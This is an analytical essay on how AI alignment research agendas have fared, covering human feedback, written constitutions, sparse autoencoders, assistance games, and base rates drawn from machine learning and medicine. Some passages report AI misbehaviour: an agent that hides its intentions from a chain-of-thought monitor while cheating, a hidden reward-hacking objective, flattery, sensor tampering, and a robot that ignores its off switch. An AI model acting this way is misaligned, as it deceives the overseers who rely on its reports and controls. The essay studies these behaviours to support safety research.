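| Natural abstractions | 2022 | Find concepts that any capable learner would form | 10 | Niche | No |
| Debate | Shah, 2022 | Have two AI systems argue before a human judge | 6 | Niche | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2022 | Prove guarantees for agents that can't model their whole world | 6 | Niche | No |
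| Assistance games | Shah, 2022 | Keep an AI uncertain about what people want | 5 | Niche | No |
| Mild optimisation | Shah | Have an AI choose a good action instead of the best one | 4 | Niche | No |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2022 | Train an AI to report what it knows | 9 | Absorbed | No |
| Iterated amplification | Shah | Split hard tasks among assistants, then train a model on the result | No heading | Absorbed | No |
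| Shard theory | 2022 | Explain values as many separate learned influences | No heading | Absorbed | No |
| Impact regularization | Shah, Critch | Penalise an AI for side effects | No heading | Gone | No |
| Value extrapolation | 2022 | Extend learned goals safely to new situations | No heading | Gone | No |

One of the 14 agendas, or 7 per cent, became standard. Even if the 14 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from almost zero to 34 per cent. The rate rises to 64 per cent if agendas that found a niche count, and to 86 per cent if absorbed agendas count too. The 64 per cent figure depends on a generous definition of a niche, because six of the eight niche agendas survive only as research. If niche agendas count only when they are useful to leading developers, the rate is 3 in 14, or 21 per cent.

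The absorbed agendas required the most judgement to classify. Eliciting latent knowledge began at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit. Its researchers imagined training a "reporter" to explain what another AI believes, and noticed that a reporter trained on human answers might learn to say whatever a person would find convincing. The centre later moved to a more mathematical approach, while other groups looked for hidden knowledge inside existing models. A rater could fairly classify this outcome as a niche instead. Shard theory's followers likewise moved towards experiments, including attempts to steer a model by changing its internal activity as it runs.

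Impact regularization appeared on both lists from 2020, but the 2025 review had no heading for it. Developers still want an AI agent to avoid deleting files it doesn't need to touch, but they rely on training examples, written rules and restricted permissions rather than the general mathematical penalty researchers had hoped to find. Value extrapolation addressed the problem of training data that fits more than one interpretation. In one of its examples, every lion in a set of photographs stands in a desert and every husky stands in snow, so a program can't tell whether the labels refer to the animals or the backgrounds. The proposal was to keep every interpretation that fits the data and then pick a safe one. Thomas liked the aim but couldn't see how to build the method into the training of a large neural network.

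The early lists named the agendas before their outcomes were known, but someone choosing 14 of them in 2026 may favour those whose outcomes are easy to trace. The lists also omit some of the most active later work. AI control, the study of how to safely use a model that may be trying to sabotage its overseers, had 22 outputs in 2025. Its main early developer, Redwood Research, appears in the 2022 table for interpretability and adversarial training.

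Critch's forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Critch expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, and it is now one of the busiest areas. Agent foundations has remained neglected, as Critch predicted with a score of 7. Critch expected the score for side-effect minimisation, or impact regularization, to fall slightly from 5 to 4, but the area seems to have become more neglected. Critch gave preference learning, the only area in the cohort to become standard, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Its wide adoption doesn't contradict that low score, because Critch expected commercial demand to drive some areas forward without help from people worried about extinction.

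### The annual reviews

Gavin Leech and colleagues have published a review of technical AI safety each year since 2023. They call the reviews shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025.

For the 2025 edition, the Arb Research team collected more than 3,000 links from research archives, forums, newsletters and conference pages. A language model sorted the links roughly, and the team then went through them by hand and divided the work into about 70 agendas. Work belonged to the same agenda if it shared methods, aims or a circle of collaborators, and a paper could appear under more than one agenda. The team asked ten friends to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

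According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers attribute the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which they estimate at about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become about 290 in two years, so most of the increase probably came from the search. A rise in one agenda's count between editions is therefore weak evidence that the agenda itself expanded.

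Counts within a single edition are more comparable, and they vary widely. The 2025 review lists 57 outputs for attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models, 44 for sparse coding, 34 for tests of capabilities, 6 for debate and 4 for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. But outputs are a poor measure of effort. The review lists only 16 for alignment after the main training run, although it estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on the broader family of methods that includes it. Companies have little reason to publish every product improvement, while student projects usually end in a paper.

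*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) also lists work that had stopped or had no recent public outputs. Externalized reasoning oversight at Anthropic and a mathematical programme at xAI had no public outputs that year. A separate "graveyard" lists the Future of Humanity Institute, the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two former OpenAI teams, David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, and one group's research on how language models interact.

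Most of these entries are workplaces, and closing a workplace doesn't necessarily end its agenda. Krueger's group continued at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In 2020, Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations took place at MIRI. MIRI had turned to policy by the end of 2024, but some of its former researchers carried on elsewhere, and the 2025 review found ten outputs on the topic.

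Externalized reasoning oversight recovered faster. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, spread quickly after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, giving overseers much more text to check. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs for the agenda under a new name, chain of thought monitoring. In one of the best-known experiments, OpenAI researchers used a second model to read an agent's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the agent for suspicious reasoning, it learned to conceal its intentions and kept cheating. Tamera Lanham had anticipated a related danger in the original version of the agenda, that reinforcement learning would push a model's reasoning away from readable English.

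### When a changed agenda is still the same agenda

In 2023 Leech wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the previous five years. A forum commenter had reached almost the opposite conclusion from a list of research groups. The number of groups had grown sharply, the commenter wrote, but nearly all their agendas were at least five years old, and some had merely changed form.

The two claims can both be true because they rest on different definitions of an agenda. Leech added that the turnover would look less complete if research were grouped under very broad headings. The commenter grouped it this way, treating eliciting latent knowledge as a new version of Paul Christiano's earlier work on supervising AI systems that know more than people do. The Alignment Research Center opened in 2021, so its agenda was new in 2022 under a narrow definition, but under the commenter's definition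 the agenda was older than the centre.

The cohort's survival rate depends heavily on how survival is defined. If an agenda has to keep its name, only interpretability, debate and agent foundations clearly survived into the 2025 review, which is 3 of 14 (21 per cent). If a recognisable descendant is enough, 12 survived (86 per cent). The strict test also misleadingly counts human feedback, the most widely used of all the agendas, as lost, because the 2025 reviewers filed it under "iterative alignment".

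Readers of the 2024 edition had a similar argument about OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had planned to build an automated alignment researcher. The review listed only the team's name as inactive. One reader objected that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left. A reviewer replied that other people were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed. They had disagreed only about whether the entry referred to the team or its agenda.

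A better test than matching names is whether later researchers took a problem or a method from the earlier work, though this is harder to apply because it requires reading the papers and sometimes asking the people involved. Some agendas would still count as new. For example, early in 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This finding, called emergent misalignment, led to 17 listed outputs within the year. Earlier work on how goals generalise had laid the groundwork, but the effect surprised most of the field.

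### Learning from human feedback

The usual method has three steps. People compare pairs of outputs from a model. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the outputs they prefer. The first model then trains by reinforcement learning to produce outputs with high scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the reward model treats the chance that a person prefers A as

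P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An output that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95 per cent. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a model trained too hard to maximise the scores will produce bad outputs that score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model's behaviour.

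In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in code. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November. By 2023, according to the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, every leading laboratory was using some version of the method.

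Reinforcement learning from human feedback has continued to change. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others have replaced many human judgements with those of another AI, or with automatic checks on mathematics and code. In late 2026 it is still reasonable to call the original method standard, but a later rater might have to call it absorbed if human comparisons keep shrinking as a share of training.

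The success of reinforcement learning from human feedback in products doesn't show that it can do what alignment researchers wanted. Human raters reward what looks good to them, which isn't always what is true or useful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

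A deeper objection is that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand, so their feedback would stop being a safe guide for more capable systems, where it matters most. The 2023 essay describes this objection as widely accepted among people working on the method. Thomas had made a similar complaint in 2022, that Anthropic's effort to train a helpful, honest and harmless model might make current models behave better without helping to align much more powerful ones.

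### Constitutions and written specifications

None of the three early lists includes the idea of training a model on a written statement of principles. Anthropic published its version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, a few months after the last list. The model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the principles, and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful. The rest of the process is much the same as in training with human feedback.

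Training models with written principles reduced the need for people to read disturbing material. It also made the developers' intentions easier to inspect, because readers can understand and dispute a written rule more easily than 100,000 separate ratings. In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. That December it described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before it answers. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them.

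The annual reviews were slow to treat this as an agenda. The 2024 edition included Constitutional AI in a long list of ways to adjust a model's outputs, and labelled the list a "non-agenda". It described deliberative alignment as a new version of Constitutional AI. The 2025 edition gave specifications and constitutions their own heading, with 11 research outputs. The method is standard at Anthropic and OpenAI, but fewer details are available about some of their competitors. A study that tracked only agendas from 2022 would either miss the method or credit its success to human feedback, from which it borrowed techniques.

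Arb Research argues that specifications give developers a target for training, provide a standard for measuring how far a model has gone wrong, and become more useful as models get better at following instructions. A specification can provide that standard only if it is clear. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab gave 12 leading models a large set of requests that forced them to choose between two values, such as fairness and profit. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. In some cases the specifications contradicted themselves, and in others they were too vague to distinguish between very different answers.

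Writing down the right values also solves only part of the original problem. A model could follow its constitution only when it expects someone to check. Better wording wouldn't fix that, so developers still need ways to find out what a model will do.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network seems to store more concepts than it has units by spreading each one across many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that takes a list of activations x from inside a language model and converts it into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero. It then uses those features to rebuild the original list as x̂. Training minimises

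‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term measures how badly the copy matches the original, and the second charges a price λ for the total strength of the active features, none of which can be negative. A low price allows so many active features that the result is no easier to read than the original. A high price makes the features simpler but loses information.

Two groups showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from small language models. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation and sometimes described itself as the bridge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published large sets of features soon afterwards. Researchers hoped eventually to find the features behind deception and use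 them to tell whether a model was safe.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tested whether the features the autoencoders found in a model's activations helped to detect users with harmful intentions. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better, especially on requests unlike its training examples. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The test covered only one kind of task, and it favoured the probe in one respect, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it.

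By the end of the year, members of the team were arguing for what they called pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes this as using light tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network, and estimates that 30 to 60 people were working on it. Even so, the number of papers on sparse coding didn't collapse. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs on it, more than under any other interpretability heading. Many of those projects probably began before the reassessment, and the count includes papers that criticise the method.

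Other results for sparse autoencoders were more encouraging. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in reward models, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. The teams didn't know what to look for, which is when a broad catalogue of features should help most and a probe least. Anthropic has since used such features to examine its models before release. For its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it used them to study episodes in which the model worked out one answer but kept writing another. In December 2025, Google DeepMind published a new collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

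Sparse autoencoders are standard in a niche, where researchers use them to generate ideas about what a model is doing, which they must then test by other means. Nobody can yet use the features to show that a model has no deceptive plans, because a feature dictionary leaves out some of the network's activity, and that missing part could contain a plan.

### Assistance games

Assistance games began as theory. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to learn them from what the person does. In a follow-up, the researchers showed why such a robot might let someone switch it off.

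Suppose that a robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the third choice is worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so it is never worse than the other two. Take an action with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but asking is worth 6, because the person blocks the bad cases.

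The argument is weaker if people make mistakes. If the person decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5 and is still the best choice. But if the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking the same person only 8.9, so the robot would ignore the off switch. Shah argued more generally in a review that an AI which had learned everything it could about people's preferences would behave like any other system that maximises a fixed goal. That would be safe only if the AI had started with the right possibilities and had interpreted people's behaviour correctly.

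The practical difficulty was getting any of this into a large neural network. Thomas put the chance that deep learning would lead to human-level AI at about 95 per cent and thought assistance games might make sense only under some other approach. Eli broadly agreed. Deep learning has since become more dominant, but the agenda has continued on a small scale. The 2024 and 2025 reviews each list five outputs. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without being told which house they had in mind. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to check one by one, but the assistant still reduced the number of actions people had to take.

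The 2024 review calls learning from human feedback an industrialised form of this kind of research. If that is right, assistance games were absorbed into one of the field's most successful techniques, though the resemblance is only partial. A chatbot trained on human feedback learns from people's choices, but the usual training doesn't keep it explicitly uncertain about what they want. In the theory, the robot let people switch it off because of that uncertainty.

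### Research, use and success

Twelve of the 14 agendas in the cohort survive as research in some form, leading developers use three, and none has achieved its original aim. An agenda can do well on one of these outcomes without doing well on the others. Developers routinely use human feedback, although researchers widely doubt that it will work on much more capable systems. Debate has shown promise in tests, but companies don't regularly use it to train or check their models.

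In one such test, from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and a weaker AI judge improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Reading comprehension is a favourable setting for debate, because the debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine. A dispute about the safety of a new AI system would seldom offer such clear evidence.

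Tests of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, have also relied on questions whose answers people already knew. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2. With some adjustments to the method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the model that supplied the labels. The method worked much less well for the reward models used to train chatbots. Having the correct answers let the researchers measure success, but the method is intended for tasks where people can't reliably judge the answers.

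The zero for original aims partly reflects timing. Most of these agendas are aimed at systems that people can no longer check directly, and a method that works well on today's models may fail on those systems. An agenda can already be shown to fail, as when a penalty for bad reasoning teaches a model to hide that reasoning, but it can't yet be shown to have succeeded. A rater who counted only complete success would therefore give human feedback the same score as value extrapolation, which hardly anyone remembers.

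## Whether the machine learning record is a fair guide to alignment research

Only one of the 14 alignment agendas in the cohort became standard, and 14 cases are too few to forecast the next one confidently. Researchers have tested far more machine learning techniques, so a funder considering a new agenda might use their success rate as a base rate. That makes sense only if agendas and techniques tend to succeed or fail for similar reasons.

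### From a count to a forecast

In the 2026 retest of changes to the Transformer, two of 19 changes (10.5 per cent) beat the baseline after statistical correction, and one of those two (5.3 per cent of the 19) also trained successfully at the larger size. Raw success rates from small samples make poor forecasts. For example, if none of the 19 had succeeded, forecasting from the raw rate would mean predicting that no future change could work.

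Statisticians avoid this by treating the true success rate p as unknown. They start with a prior, a curve that shows how plausible each value of p seemed before the count. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1).

After s successes in n cases, the updated curve is another beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + n − s. Its mean is (a + s)/(a + b + n). Setting a and b to 0.5, a common choice when little is known, amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the data.

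With two successes in 19, the mean is 2.5/20, or 12.5 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 29.7 per cent. With one success, the mean is 7.5 per cent and the interval runs from 0.6 to 22.1 per cent. With no successes, the mean would still be 2.5 per cent.

The mean is the forecast for one more change chosen in the same way. The interval shows how much that forecast might shift with more data. If another team retested 19 new changes and found six successes, the combined estimate would rise to 8.5/39, or 22 per cent. The estimate also depends on the prior. A prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible (a = b = 1) gives 14.3 per cent for two successes and 9.5 per cent for one. Google's 2021 retest, in which six of 51 variants beat the baseline on every measure, also gives 12.5 per cent with the first prior. Its interval is narrower, at roughly 5 to 23 per cent,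 but this overstates the precision because many of the variants were versions of the same few ideas.

A forecaster can then take account of evidence about the particular case. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the agenda works) / P(evidence if it doesn't).

An agenda with a 10 per cent chance of working has odds of 1 to 9. If an experiment produces a result that is three times as likely when an agenda works as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The same result would raise a forecast of 7.5 per cent to 20 per cent, and one of 12.5 per cent to 30 per cent. If 60 per cent of working agendas and 20 per cent of the others would produce the result, failing to find it lowers a 10 per cent forecast to about 5 per cent.

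Ioannidis works through a similar case from medicine. A treatment has odds of 1 to 10 of being effective, and researchers test it in a small trial with only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if there is none. A positive result is four times likelier if the treatment works than if it doesn't, but after such a result the chance that it works is still only 29 per cent. If the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, a positive result would raise the chance that the treatment works to 62 per cent.

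The new evidence has to be something the base rate doesn't already include. Most of the changes in the 2026 retest had looked good in their inventors' own papers, yet the success rate was low. An encouraging first paper puts a new method in the same reference class but gives no reason to expect more of it than of the others.

### Reasons to expect similar odds

Experimental alignment research is largely a branch of machine learning. Its researchers have the same training and software as other machine learning researchers and send their papers to many of the same conferences, so they have the same reasons to report the best of several variants and to compare it with a weak baseline. Sparse autoencoders had attracted much research before Google DeepMind's researchers found that a simple linear probe did better at one practical task. Many defences against adversarial inputs, an area of machine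 learning close to safety research, looked strong at publication but failed when other researchers tested them carefully.

An alignment method also has to run on whatever systems developers build, so it can fail because the rest of the field moves on. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made this argument in 2022, describing how a new approach can replace most earlier methods at once. In their view, few language techniques from before BERT, a Transformer released in 2018, still mattered, and vision techniques from before the 2012 ImageNet contest had almost no influence. They concluded that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful, but could have built data sets or trained researchers, which would have lasted longer.

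Hendrycks and Woodside's main example is computer vision. In the 1980s many researchers treated vision as a problem in applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and optimisation. By the 1990s they had largely completed the geometric analysis, but computers still couldn't reliably recognise objects. Reliable recognition came later, from learning methods that used far more data and computing power. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that researchers can't choose what kind of solution a problem will have, however able they are and however attractive a mathematical solution would be. If alignment is like vision in this way, the example counts more heavily against agent foundations than against work on training methods.

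The history of vision is only one case, and parts of it are less bleak than Hendrycks and Woodside suggest. Engineers still use the geometry to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, so it counts as standard in a niche on the five-outcome scale. Backpropagation, a piece of calculus, was around for decades before computers could make full use of it.

Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that reinforcement learning was due for an upheaval, which might make safety methods designed for it obsolete. Since then, developers have made reinforcement learning a major part of training language models. Impact regularization, which researchers had mostly studied in small simulated worlds, has disappeared. But learning from human feedback, which began with simulated robots in 2017, moved to language models and became standard. A change of architecture is therefore a serious risk to an alignment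 method, but some methods survive it.

### Reasons to expect different odds

Machine learning has a fairly strict way to discard methods, and much of alignment research lacks one. Hendrycks and Woodside stress that machine learning advances through automatic measurements, which are comparable across methods and are quicker, cheaper and less noisy than people's judgements. A translation method that scores two BLEU points below its rival soon loses its users. Alignment researchers have no agreed score for whether an agenda would keep a much more capable system under control, so an agenda can continue for years without clear progress or failure. This may be why 12 of the 14 agendas survive as research although none has achieved its original aim.

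The comparison is fairer where alignment researchers have a test. When a team hides an objective in a model and asks others to find it, the result is about as clear as a benchmark score. A base rate from controlled retests should be a better guide to such work than to a theory of what goals are.

An agenda is also broader than a technique, which can raise or lower its odds. Having several independent ways to reach its aim raises them, but many agendas need several things to go right together. If an agenda has three necessary steps, and each step has four independent candidate methods with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of completing any one step is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, and the chance of completing all three is only 4 per cent. We therefore can't determine an agenda's odds from a base rate for techniques without knowing how the agenda's parts depend on one another.

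Wide adoption also means something different in alignment. Developers keep an optimizer because it trains models efficiently, which is its purpose. They may keep an alignment method because it makes a product more pleasant to use, whether or not it would restrain a dangerous system. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning. On that view, the one agenda in the cohort that became standard is mainly a commercial success. Low adoption can mislead too, because a company may reject an effective safety method that makes its product slower or more expensive.

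Finally, a failed agenda may still have been worth pursuing. An optimizer that loses to AdamW teaches researchers little, whereas an attempt to make a model's reasoning safe by penalising suspicious thoughts taught them that the model may learn to hide those thoughts. Developers who know this can avoid the mistake. The benefit depends on people publishing what went wrong, and researchers in both fields tend to say less about work that failed. A survival rate does not measure what failures teach, so it may be a fair guide to how often agendas reach their aims and still understate their value.

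### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, is harsher in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. He argues that the field favours easy problems over those that could decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth uses an example to explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is so hard, sees she has made no progress and leaves for other work. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and stays. Funders can easily see that Bob has results, but not whether those results matter, so over time the field fills with people like Bob.

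Some researchers also turn away from hard problems before funders have any influence. Another of Wentworth's characters, Carol, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Researchers could then no longer find faults by looking for them, which would break the usual cycle of trial and correction. She sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier within seconds. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

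If Wentworth is right, a count of surviving agendas mostly measures how easily each one produces visible results. The output counts for 2025 fit this account, with 57 for attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models and 10 for agent foundations, but they would look much the same if the first kind of work were more useful. Wentworth assumes the field is in a poor state without trying to prove it, and accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The essay therefore offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is.

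One commenter replied that critics had once dismissed neural networks in much the same way. Older language researchers insisted that the networks learned only surface patterns and were no closer to real understanding, a view that became steadily harder to defend. Wentworth answered that most work in any field is poor, but that in alignment even the most popular work is poor and is unlikely to stay useful once other parts of the problem change. A further comment pointed out that popularity had been a bad guide in machine learning too, since many academics disliked GPT-2, and the 2020 study of how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed at first. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability, one of the busiest areas in alignment, might plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it probably does.

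Other readers saw the opposite danger, that a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on the wrong problem or a hopeless approach, because theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Alice may have been right to stop. Someone involved with MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, also disputed the facts in Wentworth's account of recruitment. Wentworth had blamed university clubs for supplying ordinary science undergraduates, but undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of participants in the four most recent MATS rounds.

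The cohort can't show whether researchers give up on hard problems too soon or too late. It would help if researchers stated in advance which results would persuade them that an agenda was failing. A funder could then distinguish Bob's useful small steps from work he would have continued whatever he found.

### Which past cases count

People were arguing about whether to use base rates for AI before most alignment agendas existed. On a mailing list in 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the outside view needs cases that are almost independent draws from one distribution, and that no such cases existed for the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that much looser comparisons can be useful. For example, a forecaster could collect past predictions of events that people had called unprecedented and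 count how many came true. Another message in the thread objected that someone who has to invent a reference class isn't taking an outside view.

Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) develops the objection, arguing that the best evidence for the outside view comes from everyday tasks. In one experiment, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people without such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Forecasting a task like this from earlier ones is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

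People have compared self-improving AI with at least three different sets of past cases, or reference classes. One writer chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson chose earlier accelerations in growth, from the first animal brains to industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky suggested the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, which point to a still more radical change. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their examples. Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and would rather reason from causes to weak, general predictions.

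The machine learning record can also support very different estimates, depending on how success is defined. In the retest of optimizers, seven of ten rivals were generally faster than AdamW on smaller models. An optimist could count those seven as successes and, with the same prior, estimate a success rate of 68 per cent. A pessimist could define success as doubling the speed and get 4.5 per cent from the same ten.

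Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the dispute. Hanson had debated the details for years, so he was not using a base rate to end the conversation. He also described the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He thought the dispute was about which concepts were well grounded, and that a concept such as "self-improving" needed a track record as much as any reference class did. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects every base rate for alignment, because rejecting them all leaves only theories that may never have predicted anything.

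Yudkowsky's barrel, however, provides a usable test. A reference class is sound if the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. A new activation function passes when compared with the 19 changes in the 2026 retest. A new probe or training objective for alignment comes close, since it runs on the same networks and researchers can score it in similar ways. A programme to define agency mathematically clearly fails. The machine learning record is therefore a reasonable guide to many individual alignment methods, but a weak one to whole agendas, especially theoretical ones.

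Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) argues instead that the term has come to cover too much. Kokotajlo had once urged people to use the outside view more, but then noticed them applying the name to trend lines, averages of several models, expert opinion, corrections for bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for reference classes was making other methods seem credible, though nobody had tested them in the same way. Kokotajlo proposed dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the actual method.

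A later review of the essay called this too absolute. The reviewer argued that people also misuse the word "truth", and that it is better to ask what someone means. In the reviewer's experience, the slogan had tended to harm conversations. Kokotajlo agreed that the moderate version was sensible but stood by the stronger one, and said others had found the slogan helpful. The two positions differ little in practice. Others can check and dispute the claim "one in 19, in a single retest of changes to the Transformer", but not "most alignment research fails, on the outside view".

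Kokotajlo's summary of research on skilled forecasters suggests a compromise. These forecasters often break a question into parts, look for a base rate for each part and only then adjust. For example, a hypothetical plan to detect deception by reading a model's activations has to meet three conditions. First, the detector has to pass a fair test. The retests, adjusted for some good evidence, might justify a 30 per cent chance of that. Second, it has to keep working on the next architecture, which might have a 70 per cent chance if it passed the test. Third, deceptive plans have to leave a readable trace in much more capable models. No reference class exists for this, so the forecaster has to guess, say, 50 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall chance of 10.5 per cent, and anyone who disagrees can say which figure is wrong.

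### Promising findings in medicine

Medicine is a reference class outside computing, and its cases have had much longer to succeed or fail. The original count of the 101 promising medical findings is in Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis's *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). The next table uses the same prior to convert the results for medicine, machine learning and alignment into estimates.

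| Reference class | Definition of success | Time allowed | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer changes, 2021 retest | Beats the baseline on all five measures | One test | 6 of 51 | 12.5% |
| Transformer changes, 2026 retest | Beats the baseline and trains at the larger size | One test | 1 of 19 | 7.5% |
| Alignment agendas listed in 2020 and 2022 | Leading developers use its methods by default | 4 to 7 years | 1 of 14 | 10.0% |
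| Biomedical findings | Licensed clinical use | About 20 years | 5 of 101 | 5.4% |
| Biomedical findings | Wide clinical use | About 20 years | 1 of 101 | 1.5% |

The estimates are all low, but they happen to be similar partly because of the definitions used. Counting every biomedical finding with at least one positive randomized trial would raise the medical figure to 19 per cent, and counting alignment agendas that found a niche would raise the alignment figure to 63 per cent.

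More recent studies of medicine show the same pattern. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined systematic reviews from many fields. Half of the treatments tested in animals had reached a human study and 40 per cent a randomized trial, but only 5 per cent had received approval.

Approval, like adoption by an AI company, is an imperfect sign that something works. *The 5% Problem* points out that a treatment can also fail to gain approval because it is unprofitable, hard to manufacture or badly tested, so misleading animal experiments are only part of the reason for the low figure. A treatment can also succeed at something other than its tested purpose. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 83 drugs for acute injuries that had progressed from tests in small rodents to human trials. Three were new drugs approved for the tested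 use and four more were successes with caveats, for a combined rate of 8 per cent. Another 29, including statins, were approved only for a different use, and counting them raises the rate to 43 per cent. Similarly, developers have adopted human feedback for making chatbots helpful, but its value for controlling much more capable systems is unproven.

Early results in medicine have sometimes been a poor basis for choosing what to pursue. Ioannidis cites a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tried in animals. Those that went on to human tests had reduced the damage in animals by about as much as those that didn't, so researchers must have chosen them for some reason other than the size of the effect.

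Company involvement was a much better predictor of which biomedical findings reached human trials. When a paper had an author who worked in industry, the finding moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may have sped up the work, or joined projects that already looked easiest to develop. The same ambiguity applies to alignment research, where training with human feedback came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and training with a constitution came from Anthropic.

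In medicine and alignment, unlike in most of machine learning, researchers work on a substitute for the real target. A drug that helps mice may not help people, and an alignment method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. Medical researchers can eventually run a trial on a few hundred patients and see who recovers, but alignment researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most, and a first test might itself be dangerous.

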